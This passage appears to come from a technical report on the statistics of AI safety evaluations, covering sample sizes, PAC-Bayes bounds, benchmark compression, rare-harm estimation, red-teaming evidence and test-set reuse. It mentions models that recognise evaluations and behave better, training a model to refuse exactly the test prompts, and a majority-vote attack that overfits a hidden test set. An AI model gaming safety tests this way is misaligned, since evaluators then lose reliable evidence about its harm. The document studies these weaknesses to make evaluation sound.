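An evaluator who wants the mean harm over Q usually runs m models on the same n prompts and averages all the scores. Each score is the sum of four parts: the mean harm over all models and prompts, the amount by which this model is more harmful than average, the amount by which this prompt elicits more harm than average, and a remainder. The remainder contains interactions, such as a prompt that trips up one model and no other, along with the randomness of the replies. If the evaluator draws the models and the prompts independently, the variance of the overall average is

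(variance between models)/m + (variance between prompts)/n + (variance of the remainder)/(mn).

Adding prompts does not reduce the error from sampling models. If population harm varies between models with a standard deviation of 3 points, sampling nine models contributes a standard error of 3/√9 = 1 point, however many prompts the evaluator uses.

To see what this means for planning, take a mean harm of 5% with yes-or-no scores. The total variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, of which differences between models account for 0.0009. Suppose that 40% of the rest comes from prompts that elicit more harm from every model, and 60% from the remainder. Some possible designs are:

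| Design | Replies to judge | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 9 models, 738 prompts each | 6,642 | 1.14 points |
| 9 models, 7,380 prompts each | 66,420 | 1.01 points |
| 36 models, 738 prompts each | 26,568 | 0.72 points |
| 738 prompts, a new model for each | 738 | 0.80 points |

With nine models, using ten times as many prompts barely improves the estimate of the family average. The last design gives a better estimate than the first with a ninth as many replies, but it requires access to 738 models and gives no estimate for any individual model.

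The evaluator must also estimate how much the models differ, and nine models give only a rough estimate. If their population harms follow a bell curve, an observed standard deviation of 3 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 2 to 5.7. The 95% margin on the mean is then about 2.3 points, rather than the 2 given by a normal approximation. These figures are misleading when one rare model causes most of the harm. In the family of ten fine-tunes with one careless member, the true standard deviation is 12 points, but an evaluator whose sample misses that member will see no differences.

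Testing more models doesn't remove the error from the choice of prompts either. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, analyse this for a fixed list of models and a random subset of a benchmark. If each model's score has a standard error of s₁, and the scores of any two models have a correlation of ρ across items, the error that the models share has a standard deviation of

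s₁·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

As m grows, this falls toward a minimum of s₁√ρ. In the example above, s₁ is about 0.8 points and ρ is 0.4, so the minimum is about 0.5 points. Ling and colleagues attribute the correlation to shared architectures, overlapping training data and distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs.

When models behave alike, their errors are correlated, so an unlucky test set tends to misestimate many of them in the same direction. On more than 70 benchmarks, Ling and colleagues found that most random subsets gave small errors but a few gave much larger ones. The δ/η bound holds however the errors are correlated, but an evaluator who finds one estimate badly wrong should suspect the others from the same test set.

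### When some models become more likely

A change in the models doesn't by itself weaken the per-model guarantee. It applies to any new model, however unusual, if the model's developers had no contact with the test and the evaluator runs the whole frozen set on it. The guarantee may not hold if test results influence which models come next, or if the evaluator uses results on old models to draw conclusions about new ones.

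Suppose the company tests a large collection of fine-tunes, discards the 90% with the highest test-set harm and offers the rest to customers. Each remaining model is now ten times as likely to reach a customer as it was under Q. If the test misestimated 1% of the original collection, all of those models could remain and make up 10% of what is offered. A model's new probability divided by its old one is called the density ratio. If this ratio is at most r for every model, the misestimated share can grow at most r-fold.

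The limit applies to every new distribution with a ratio of at most r, including one that the company chose after looking at the results. To keep the misestimated share of survivors to 1%, the evaluator must keep it to 0.1% among the original models. At a tolerance of 1 point and 99% confidence, this raises the number of prompts needed from 49,500 to about 61,000. But if the company keeps only the best of 500 fine-tunes, that model becomes 500 times as likely. The limit is then 500 times 1%, which exceeds 100% and is uninformative, so the company needs a guarantee that covers all 500 models at once.

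Density ratios also limit what an evaluator can infer about new models without running them. Harm scores are never negative, so the mean harm can grow at most r-fold as well. In the family of ten fine-tunes, the mean is 5%. If every customer switched to the careless fine-tune, its probability would rise tenfold and the mean harm would be 41%, within the tenfold limit of 50%.

If the new models had zero probability under Q, the density ratio is infinite and the old results imply nothing about them. This happens when a company adopts a training method that nobody had used before, or when someone trains a model to refuse exactly the prompts on the test. The evaluator can still run the frozen set on the new models. The per-model guarantee makes the result trustworthy for the new training method if the test had no influence on that method, but no guarantee holds for the model trained on the test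 prompts.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

The largest density ratio is a crude measure, because it can be enormous on account of one model that was extremely rare and is now merely rare. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over the new distribution P instead:

KL(P‖Q) = the expected value of ln( P(f)/Q(f) ), for a model f drawn from P.

It is zero when P and Q are the same, and at most ln 10 (about 2.3) when no model is more than ten times as likely under P as under Q. It is infinite if P includes models that were impossible under Q.

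A PAC-Bayes bound uses this divergence to limit the error for every P at once. The evaluator must fix Q before drawing the test set, but anyone may choose P afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n prompts, the average test-set harm over P differs from the average population harm over P by at most

√( (KL(P‖Q) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, ln(2√n/δ) is about 8.3. The bound is about 2 points if the distribution hasn't changed, 7 points if the KL divergence is 100, and 22 points if it is 1,000.

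The proof starts from one fixed model. Write g for the gap between its test-set harm and its population harm. Large gaps are so unlikely that the expected value of exp(2ng²) over draws of the test set is at most 2√n. This stays true when the evaluator averages over models drawn from Q, since Q doesn't depend on the test set. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of exp(2ng²) over Q is at most 2√n/δ. The last step is an inequality that connects averages under two distributions. For any quantity u that varies between models,

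average of u under P ≤ KL(P‖Q) + ln( average of eᵘ under Q ).

Setting u = 2ng² and dividing by 2n limits the average squared gap under P, and taking the square root gives the bound. The last inequality holds for every P with no further probabilistic argument, so the bound still holds if P is chosen after seeing the results.

The bound is on an average over P, so individual models can be much further off. The proof also limits the average squared gap, in which overestimates and underestimates can't cancel. For a KL divergence of 100, the root-mean-square gap is at most 7.4 points, so at most about 14% of the models in P can be off by 20 points or more, though the result doesn't identify which ones.

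For a single model, the average and the individual are the same thing. If Q gives equal weight to M models and P puts all its weight on one of them, the KL divergence is ln M, and the bound becomes

√( ln(2M√n/δ) / (2n) ).

This bound is the union bound for a finite list with an extra factor of √n inside the logarithm. For 1,000 models and 10,000 prompts, it gives 2.8 points, compared with 2.3 for the union bound.

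Accepting this small loss lets the evaluator give some models more weight in advance. If Q gives a model a probability of 10%, that model contributes ln 10 = 2.3 to the numerator, while a model with a probability of one in a million contributes 13.8. For the adapters with 13 trainable numbers of 16 bits each, equal weights on all settings give a KL divergence of 208·ln 2, or 144, and a bound of 8.7 points at 10,000 prompts. If the evaluator expects developers to use simple settings and gives those more weight, the bound becomes tighter for them and looser for the others.

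With continuous weights, a single fine-tune has probability zero, so the KL divergence is infinite unless someone adds noise. Q could be the base model with Gaussian noise added to its weights, and P the fine-tune with noise from the same distribution. The KL divergence is then the squared distance between the two original sets of weights, divided by twice the variance of the noise. Suppose training moves each of a million weights by a hundredth of the noise's standard deviation. The KL divergence is 50, and 10,000 prompts give a bound of 5.4 points. If training moves each weight ten times as far, the KL divergence is 5,000 and the bound is 50 points, which is useless. Both bounds apply to the noisy fine-tune, not the one the company ships, and enough noise to keep the bound small may ruin the replies.

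### Small test sets chosen with the help of older models

Running a large test on a large model takes a lot of computing time. HELM, a suite of many tests, took 4,200 GPU hours for one model with 176 billion parameters, according to Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. Researchers in benchmark compression have therefore looked for small subsets of a benchmark that predict a model's score on all of it. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, reported that 100 curated questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on the subject and concluded that no compression ratio is safe for all benchmarks.

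Many of these methods learn from records of how earlier models did on each item. They may select items that represent clusters of similar ones, or fit a formula that converts results on a few items into a full score. Either way, the test depends on the earlier models. A random subset doesn't depend on them, so its per-model guarantee also holds for later models. A union bound over every subset the curator might have chosen doesn't give a curated subset a useful guarantee, because there are about 10²⁵⁶ ways to pick 100 questions from 14,000 and the resulting tolerance is over 100 points. A curated subset may still work well, but only experiments can show that it does.

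Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 models. Every method could use the complete results of some models, and estimated the full scores of the others from 50 items per model. In one experiment, the researchers split the models at random. In the other, the complete results came from the weakest half of the models, and the methods estimated the scores of the top 30%, which is closer to what happens when a developer tests a new model.

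Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, ran a similar comparison on seven benchmarks, using 10% of the items and the records of 30 models. Their own method, mRMR++, looks for items that are informative about the full score without duplicating each other, then fits a regression. The average errors were:

| Study and method | Similar models | Stronger models |
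|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: plain random subset | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Zhang and colleagues: best of 10,000 random subsets, with regression | 2.7 points | 12.8 points |
| Zhang and colleagues: random subset with AIPW correction | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |
| Bowyer and colleagues: plain random subset | 2.8 points | 3.1 points |
| Bowyer and colleagues: mRMR++ | 1.5 points | 10.5 points |

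The methods that did best on similar models were off by more than 10 points on stronger ones, while the plain random subset was about as accurate on both. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of items from 50 to 200, the random subset's error on stronger models fell from 4.6 points to 2.0, but the regression method's fell only from 12.8 to 11.1. Most of the regression method's error came from applying a formula to models unlike those it was fitted to, and adding items doesn't correct the formula.

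Bowyer and colleagues also measured how well estimated scores ranked models, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the full benchmark. With mRMR++, agreement fell from 0.84 on similar models to 0.51 on stronger ones, while with the random subset it stayed at about 0.76. A company choosing between its newest models would have done better with random items than with the compressed test.

Even on similar models, the gains from compression are modest. Zhang and colleagues write that random sampling beats every other method when it uses twice as many items. Their averages don't quite support this, since random sampling had an error of 3.3 points with 100 items and the best method had 2.7 with 50. Still, doubling a random sample closes most of the gap and doesn't require records of older models.

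In Zhang and colleagues' averages, AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) was the only method to beat plain sampling on stronger models. It predicts the new model's result on every item from how older models did on that item. It then takes the new model's average on the tested items and adds the average prediction for the whole benchmark minus the average prediction for the tested items. This compensates if the tested items happen to be easier than the rest. If the predictions are useless, the adjustment is mostly noise around zero, so a poor match between old and new models reduces precision without introducing a large systematic error. The advantage on stronger models was small, with AIPW reducing the error by about 13% with 50 items and by 2% with 200.

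Higher capability in new models seems to be a more serious problem for compression than a new developer. Bowyer and colleagues also held out one developer's model family at a time, such as Qwen or Llama, and trained the methods on the rest. The error of mRMR++ was 1.5 points, the same as on familiar families, compared with 2.7 for a random subset. They caution that the held-out models covered a narrower range of performance, which may have made the task easier. But in Ling, Zhong and colleagues' tests, every method that learned from past records did worse than random sampling on new families, newer models and models from a different score range. Their main experiments gave these methods the records of only five earlier models, and the comparison didn't include mRMR++, so the two results may be compatible.

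Ling and colleagues found that older models can still help if they are used only to choose the test items. Their method, BestRand, draws 128 random subsets and runs five older models on a larger random pool of items. It keeps the subset on which those models' average scores are closest to their averages on the pool. A new model's score is then its plain average on that subset, with no fitted formula. When the researchers selected subsets with older models and tested newer ones, the average error was 1.73 points, compared with 2.01 for a single random subset and 2.27 for the tinyBenchmarks method.

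BestRand also allows a formal guarantee, because each of its 128 candidates is a random subset. For a new model fixed in advance, the chance that the chosen subset gives a misleading score is at most 128 times the chance for a single random subset. To guarantee a score within 5 points of the full-benchmark score with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need 1,709 items, compared with 738 for a single random subset. This increase allows for the worst case when choosing among the candidates, and has no bearing on the improvement that Ling and colleagues measured. As with all compression, the benchmark's own sampling error must be added.

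These experiments mostly measured ability rather than harm, and results could differ for a safety test. But the same problem can arise if an evaluator keeps only the prompts that older chatbots answered harmfully. A new chatbot may refuse all of those but respond harmfully to prompts that the older ones handled well. In their survey, Ling and colleagues recommend testing compressed benchmarks on newly released models and updating them when they no longer represent the full benchmark.

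An evaluator can also save prompts by using only the results of the model under test. As results come in, the Cer-Eval algorithm of Wang and colleagues divides the prompts into groups with scores as similar as possible, and draws the next prompt from the group that contributes most to the uncertainty. On three benchmarks, it needed 60% to 80% of the prompts to estimate GPT-4o's performance about as accurately as the full test, with a 95% guarantee. But different models then answer different prompts, so the evaluator loses the extra precision of comparing them on the same ones.

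## Rare and severe harms

A tolerance of 1 percentage point is too coarse for a harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses. An estimate of zero would be within tolerance whether the true rate was 0.001% or 0.9%, which is 900 times higher. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), people query language models billions of times a day. At one billion queries a day, the lower rate would produce 10,000 harmful replies daily and the higher rate 9 million.

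### Relative accuracy

Shrinking the tolerance to match a harm rate of one in 100,000 requires about 18 billion prompts under Hoeffding's inequality, which has to hold for any true rate. Even then, an estimate of zero would count as accurate.

An evaluator can instead limit the error to a fraction η of the true rate p. For any η up to 1, the Chernoff bound, which takes the rarity of the harm into account, gives a sufficient number of prompts:

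n = 3·ln(2/δ) / (η²p).

With δ = 0.05, estimating a harm rate p to within half its value takes 44/p prompts, or 4.4 million for a harm of one in 100,000. Estimating it to within a tenth takes 111 million. The expected number of harmful replies to n prompts is np, so the less precise estimate needs enough prompts to produce about 44 expected harmful replies, however rare they are. The normal approximation lowers this to 15, or 1.5 million prompts.

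### Tests that find no harm

Few evaluators can check millions of replies, so a test for a rare harm usually finds no harmful replies. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none on n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn) and so is below δ whenever p exceeds ln(1/δ)/n. At δ = 0.05 the logarithm is about 3, so an evaluator who finds no harmful replies can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 3/n. With 10,000 prompts, this limit is 0.03%, while Hoeffding's inequality would give 1.2%. If the test finds one harmful reply, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

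For M models, the union bound replaces δ with δ/M, and the limit for every model with a clean result becomes

ln(M/δ) / n.

For 1,000 models and 10,000 prompts, the upper limit on the harm rate of any model with a clean result is about 0.1%. A company can therefore choose any checkpoint with a clean result and still have a useful guarantee, provided nobody used the prompts to build the checkpoints. For the family of all adapters with 13 trainable 16-bit numbers, the limit is 147/n, where n is the number of prompts, or 1.5% with 10,000 prompts. For adapters with a million such numbers, limiting the rate to 1% would take 1.1 billion prompts.

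False alarms by the judge matter more when harm is rare. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. In a test of 10,000 prompts, it will flag about ten harmless replies, while a harm that occurs in one reply in 100,000 will appear only 0.1 times on average. Somebody therefore has to recheck every flagged reply. Missed harms affect the calculation less. A judge that misses one harm in five raises the limit from 3/n to 3.75/n.

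The limit accounts for the randomness of the replies if the evaluator collects one reply to each prompt, but a prompt that got a safe reply may still get a harmful one on another attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks*, repeated sampling drew at least one harmful reply to many more queries than a single attempt did, even from models that had seemed safe.

### How far a clean result moves the odds

Someone deciding whether to release a model may want to know how much a clean result should change their mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this by comparing an elevated harm rate p with an acceptable rate, usually half as high. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

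[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on AdvBench divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it divides those odds by only 1.3, so a person who considered the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest change that a single result can produce within a fixed testing budget.

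The number of clean prompts needed depends on the standard of evidence. Kaur gives these figures:

| Standard | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Give a model with the elevated rate less than a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
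| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The last standard suits a regulator who initially thinks a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

Kaur also calculates that, with at most N prompts, a clean result can halve the odds only if the elevated rate is above roughly 1.4/N. For 100,000 prompts, which Kaur chose as the largest feasible test, this boundary is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 72,000. A million prompts would lower it tenfold. Comparing the elevated rate with zero instead of half its value would lower it only by a factor of two. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm lies below the boundary, because nobody has good measurements of how often the most catastrophic harms occur.

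With 520 prompts, Kaur's claim that a clean result can outweigh a single harmful reply holds only when the elevated rate is above 0.13%. Above 0.27%, one harmful reply is itself evidence for the lower rate, because the elevated rate would usually have produced more. At an elevated rate of 1%, for instance, the evaluator should expect about five. A clean result therefore outweighs a harmful reply that supports the elevated rate only between 0.13% and 0.27%. Below 0.13%, the harmful reply is stronger evidence, though it can at most double the odds of the elevated rate. A reproducible harmful reply also shows that the model is capable of the harm, and a clean test is almost no evidence that it isn't.

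The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and it assumes independent trials. If an author wrote 25 prompts from each template and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 3.4 times as large as it would be with independent trials. By this rough correction, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 153 independent ones, enough to halve the odds at a 1% rate but not to meet the other standards. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company that could benefit if readers conclude that fixed prompts are inadequate for rare harms, but anyone can check the formulas.

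### What existing test suites can support

Kaur applied the formulas to eight suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts. To meet the second standard in the table, a suite needs at least 299 prompts for a harm rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. Seven of the suites are large enough for the 1% rate, but none is large enough for the 0.1% rate. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time, and StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time.

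Comparing two models takes more prompts. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and the other 0.5%, the suites have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model. This calculation treats the two sets of results as independent, and a paired comparison on the same prompts might need fewer.

The audit used only the size of each suite and an assumed harm rate, so it doesn't rank the suites by quality. Some of them don't measure harmful replies. The 250 XSTest prompts that Kaur counted are safe requests that a model should answer, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

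Kaur also compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, so finding no harm on the test prompts doesn't by itself set an upper bound on harm in ordinary use. But the user queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks.

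Published results can be hard to interpret even when they include exact counts. In 2023, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts, each sampled five times, had led Claude 2 to give a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. From these counts, Kaur could calculate a 95% interval for the share of prompts with a harmful response (0.33% to 3.09%), but not for the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users.

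### Campaigns instead of fixed prompts

The same reasoning applies to any way of eliciting harm. Let q₁ be the chance that a red-teaming campaign succeeds against a model with elevated risk, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds of elevated risk by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

In Kaur's illustration, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a failed campaign divides the odds that a model is risky by 9. Fixed prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to do the same if risky models respond harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and acceptable models to 0.05%. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would divide the odds by only 1.5. A high attack success rate is therefore of little use unless the evaluator also knows how often the attack works on acceptable models.

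A whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, because the expert chooses each prompt based on the last reply. A second trial requires starting again with no information from the first. To estimate q₁, the evaluator needs reference models known to be capable of the harm. Kaur's percentages are invented to show the structure, and few laboratories publish real ones. If the model under test recognises the evaluation and behaves better than the reference models did, the true q₁ is lower than the estimate, so a failed campaign is weaker evidence.

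### Harm with no upper limit

Harm can vary in severity as well as frequency. For example, one chatbot might cause $1 of damage with every reply, while a second behaves identically except that one reply in 100,000 causes $10 billion. Mean damage per reply is $1 for the first and about $100,000 for the second, yet in a test of 10,000 prompts there is a 90% chance that the second looks exactly like the first. When the results are identical, an evaluator must give both chatbots the same estimate, which is off by about $50,000 or more for at least one of them.

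Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) use this construction to prove a theorem in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*. They consider an evaluator who uses real data to judge which of two models has an average score closer to the real average. If all scores lie between −B and B, a sample of order B²·log(1/δ)/ε² is enough. If scores have no limit, no finite sample is enough, even if the evaluator accepts an answer that is wrong by some fixed factor, because for any sample size the extreme outcome can be rare enough to be missed and severe enough to dominate the mean.

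In practice there is some limit to the damage a reply can do, but it may be too high to give a useful bound on the mean. If no reply can cause more than $10 billion of damage and 10,000 test replies cause none, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that mean damage is at most $3 million per reply. Lowering that bound to $1,000 would take 30 million test replies that cause no damage.

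### Caps and tail measures

One remedy is to cap the score. If the evaluator counts any damage above $1,000 as $1,000, a test of 18,445 prompts estimates the capped mean to within $10. But the second chatbot's capped mean is only about $1.01, so the cap excludes nearly all of its harm. The evaluator should also report an upper bound on how often damage exceeds the cap. If none of 10,000 replies exceeded it, that bound is 0.03%. Estimating how severe those replies might be requires evidence from outside the test.

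A measure that cuts off extreme values can still be unreliable. Aiyer and colleagues study one that records how often outcomes are at least N times as likely in reality as under the model, ignoring any excess beyond N. A tiny change in the real distribution can move a common outcome across that threshold, so the measure can jump even though no feasible sample would reveal the change. The share of prompts that a chatbot answers harmfully more than 1% of the time has a similar weakness if the rate of harmful answers is close to 1% for many prompts. The mean of capped scores doesn't jump in this way.

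A percentile works for any distribution of damage. With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of replies are worse than the worst one in a test of 2,995 prompts. This gives no limit on how much worse they are, so some evaluators prefer conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average harm in the worst share β of cases. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, uses the standard definition:

CVaR = the minimum, over all cut-offs η, of η + (average of max(h − η, 0)) / β,

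where h is the harm score. With 10,000 prompts and β = 5%, the estimate is the average of the 500 worst scores. With β = 0.1%, it depends on only ten. CVaR draws attention to severe cases, but it doesn't remove the need for an upper limit. For the second chatbot, average damage in the worst 5% of replies is about $2 million, and a test of 10,000 prompts will probably miss almost all of it.

### When only some outcomes have labels

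Severe cases can also go unnoticed when a company reviews only the conversations that a filter flagged or a user reported. Mansouri studies this problem for predictions of yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. The lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

In one example, 25% of cases have labels, half of them 0 and half 1. One predictor always answers 0 and another always answers 1. If all the hidden labels are 0, the average error in the worst half of cases is 0.25 for the first predictor and 1 for the second. If the hidden labels are all 1, the figures swap. The recorded data are identical either way, so collecting more of the same kind can't show which predictor is better.

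Mansouri has the analyst assume a limit on how much hidden cases differ from labelled ones. Among otherwise similar cases, the odds of the outcome, here a harmful reply, can differ between the two groups by at most a factor of Γ, which the analyst chooses. Suppose the company checks a quarter of its replies, finds 1% of them harmful and sets Γ = 3. The harm rate among unchecked replies is then between 0.34% and 2.9%, and the overall rate is between 0.5% and 2.5%. Gathering more labels in the same way would not narrow that range.

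For scores between 0 and 1, Mansouri derives the exact range of CVaR values that fit the data and the chosen Γ. He adds a margin for sampling error that holds for all predictors in a class at once, if the class has limited complexity and every kind of case has some chance of being labeled. In simulations, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cut the interval's average width from 0.61 to 0.15. About 0.09 of the width came from the hidden labels at every sample size.

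Uncovering some of the hidden labels reduces the ambiguity, especially if the analyst chooses those that could change the tail estimate most. Mansouri tested this by hiding some outcomes in a set of loans with known repayments. For a fixed predictor and cut-off, recovering about 16% of the hidden labels, starting with the most influential, removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity, compared with 16% for a random selection. Nobody has shown the same gain for chatbot conversations. The range is also reliable only if Γ is well chosen, which requires outside knowledge or extra labels. When Mansouri made the hidden loans differ from the labelled ones but assumed they were alike, 16 of 120 comparisons ranked the predictors in the wrong order.

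### Estimating rare failures from a model's structure

Sampling is nearly useless for estimating rates far below 1/n, where n is the sample size. The sample average is then almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰, as Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains. The Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety, proposes calculating such probabilities from the model's structure instead.

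ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a detector flags an output as catastrophic only when three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one such output would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about 3 million in total. Three million is a rough minimum, since a million samples have a 37% chance of missing a given condition, but even 100 million samples would be one ten-billionth of 10¹⁸.

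The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If one input in 10 million triggers all three at once, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁷, a hundred billion times the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸, even though each condition could still occur in only one input in a million. Someone therefore has to show from the model's internal workings that the conditions have no common cause.

ARC wants to do this with an algorithm that calculates the probability from a formal explanation of the network's structure. The explanation may be as long as the network itself and incomprehensible to humans. In its "matching sampling principle", ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation that would let the algorithm estimate the probability at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC hopes that the algorithm would do much better than sampling on trained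 networks, which have more structure to exploit, and that developers could build the explanation during training with about as much computation as the training itself.

So far there is a proof for a much simpler case. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, with random weights and bell-curve inputs. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes the means, the correlations and some higher-order cumulants, which are statistics that measure departures from a bell curve. It does this without running any inputs through the network.

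For a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, the method is provably faster than sampling by a factor on the order of the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and gives the average error over random weights, so it doesn't rule out large errors on a network designed to fool the method. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the probabilities became smaller.

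Nobody has shown this for large trained models. Training can create complicated dependencies that random weights rarely contain, and ARC reports only partial progress on two-layer networks with one trained layer. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs and of what counts as a catastrophe, and neither exists for ordinary chatbot traffic.

An unjustified independence assumption can distort estimates of rare events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested estimation methods on small trained transformers with one, two or four layers. Each method estimated how often a model would choose a particular next word or word fragment, with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Methods that search for triggering inputs and reweight them often found none and returned zero. An earlier method by Wu and Hilton avoids this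 by splitting each internal state of the network into two parts and recombining parts from different inputs, which turns n observations into n² artificial ones. It treats the parts as independent, although the procedure only makes them uncorrelated, and it mostly overestimated rare events.

Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps, much as a one-in-a-million chance is the product of six one-in-ten chances. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, it was more accurate than the older method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the older method could score better because its estimates were more cautious. The new method relies on a fitted approximation to the distribution of internal states, so its estimates carry no guarantee if that approximation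 is wrong in the tail.

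## Reusing the test set while models are developed

When a chatbot does badly on a safety test, its developers usually change it and run the test again. After a few rounds the model depends on the test set, even if no developer has read its prompts. Whether the model's scores are still reliable depends on the kind of guarantee the evaluator started with.

### Which guarantees survive adaptive reuse

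Under a uniform guarantee, the test set is accurate for every model in the family at once, so developers can search the family however they like without finding a model whose average harm it misestimates. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) note in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that when the sample is large enough to give this guarantee, it doesn't matter whether an analyst chooses adaptively.

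For example, 29,600 test prompts were enough to keep the score of every adapter with 13 trainable numbers within 5 points of its population harm, if the developers fixed everything else beforehand. This would hold even if they tried millions of these adapters on the test set or trained on the test prompts.

A per-model guarantee gives no such protection, because it covers only models chosen independently of the test prompts. A union bound over only the models that the developers submit doesn't give it either. If a company tests 1,000 checkpoints from a finished training run, 2,120 prompts are enough for a tolerance of 5 points. If it instead tests 1,000 models in sequence and uses each result to decide how to train the next, the union bound must cover every model that it would have tested if the results had been different.

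### Counting feedback histories

The number of such models is finite if the feedback is finite. Suppose each test returns b bits. A pass-or-fail verdict is one bit, and a score from 0 to 100 rounded to the nearest 0.1 is about ten bits, since there are 1,001 possible scores and 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Assume that the developers follow a fixed procedure for turning past results into the next model. There is one possible first model, there are at most 2^b possible second models, and there are at most 2^(b(k−1)) possible models in round k. Over k rounds that makes fewer than 2^(bk) models. Anyone who knew the procedure could list them all before the evaluator drew the prompts, so the union bound gives the same formula as for adapters with k weights of b bits each:

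n = (bk·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²).

If the developers make random choices or use outside information, the argument holds for each way these could turn out, as long as the test set has no influence on them. At a tolerance of 5 points and δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Models tested | List fixed in advance | Pass or fail after each test | Score to 0.1 points after each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,199 | 2,100 | 14,600 |
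| 100 | 1,659 | 14,600 | 139,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 | 139,000 | 1.39 million |

The test set has to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. With ten-bit scores, reusing one set saves few prompts compared with the simplest precaution, drawing a fresh test set every round. For 100 rounds, fresh sets would need 1,659 prompts each, or about 166,000 in total.

Feedback requires fewer test prompts when it is predictable. Dwork and colleagues use this in SparseValidate, a procedure that answers yes-or-no questions about the test set and stops after a fixed number of alarms. Suppose an evaluator reports only "pass" or "fail" and retires the test set after the fifth failure. Most sequences of 1,000 results contain far more than five failures, so this limit rules them out and greatly reduces the number of possible models. About 7,700 prompts are then enough for 1,000 rounds, compared with 139,000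 if any sequence of results is possible.

### How a majority vote defeats a hidden test set

These numbers are sufficient, and a better proof might lower them. But *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competitions that makes linear growth unavoidable if the evaluator reports plain averages.

Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and nothing in a question helps to predict its answer. Every model then has a true accuracy of 50%. An attacker submits 1,000 models that guess at random. Their scores vary around 50% with a standard deviation of half a point, and the best score is about 51.6%. The scores are still reliable at this point, since the union bound puts all 1,000 within 2.3 points of the true accuracy with 95% confidence.

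The attacker now reverses every answer of the guessers that scored below 50%, which puts them above 50%. Each of the 1,000 guessers is then right on about 50.4% of the test questions. The attacker's last submission answers each question by majority vote among them. The correct answer leads by about 8 votes on average, while chance moves the margin by about 32 votes in either direction. The submission therefore scores about 60% on the test set, but the same model would get 50% on new questions.

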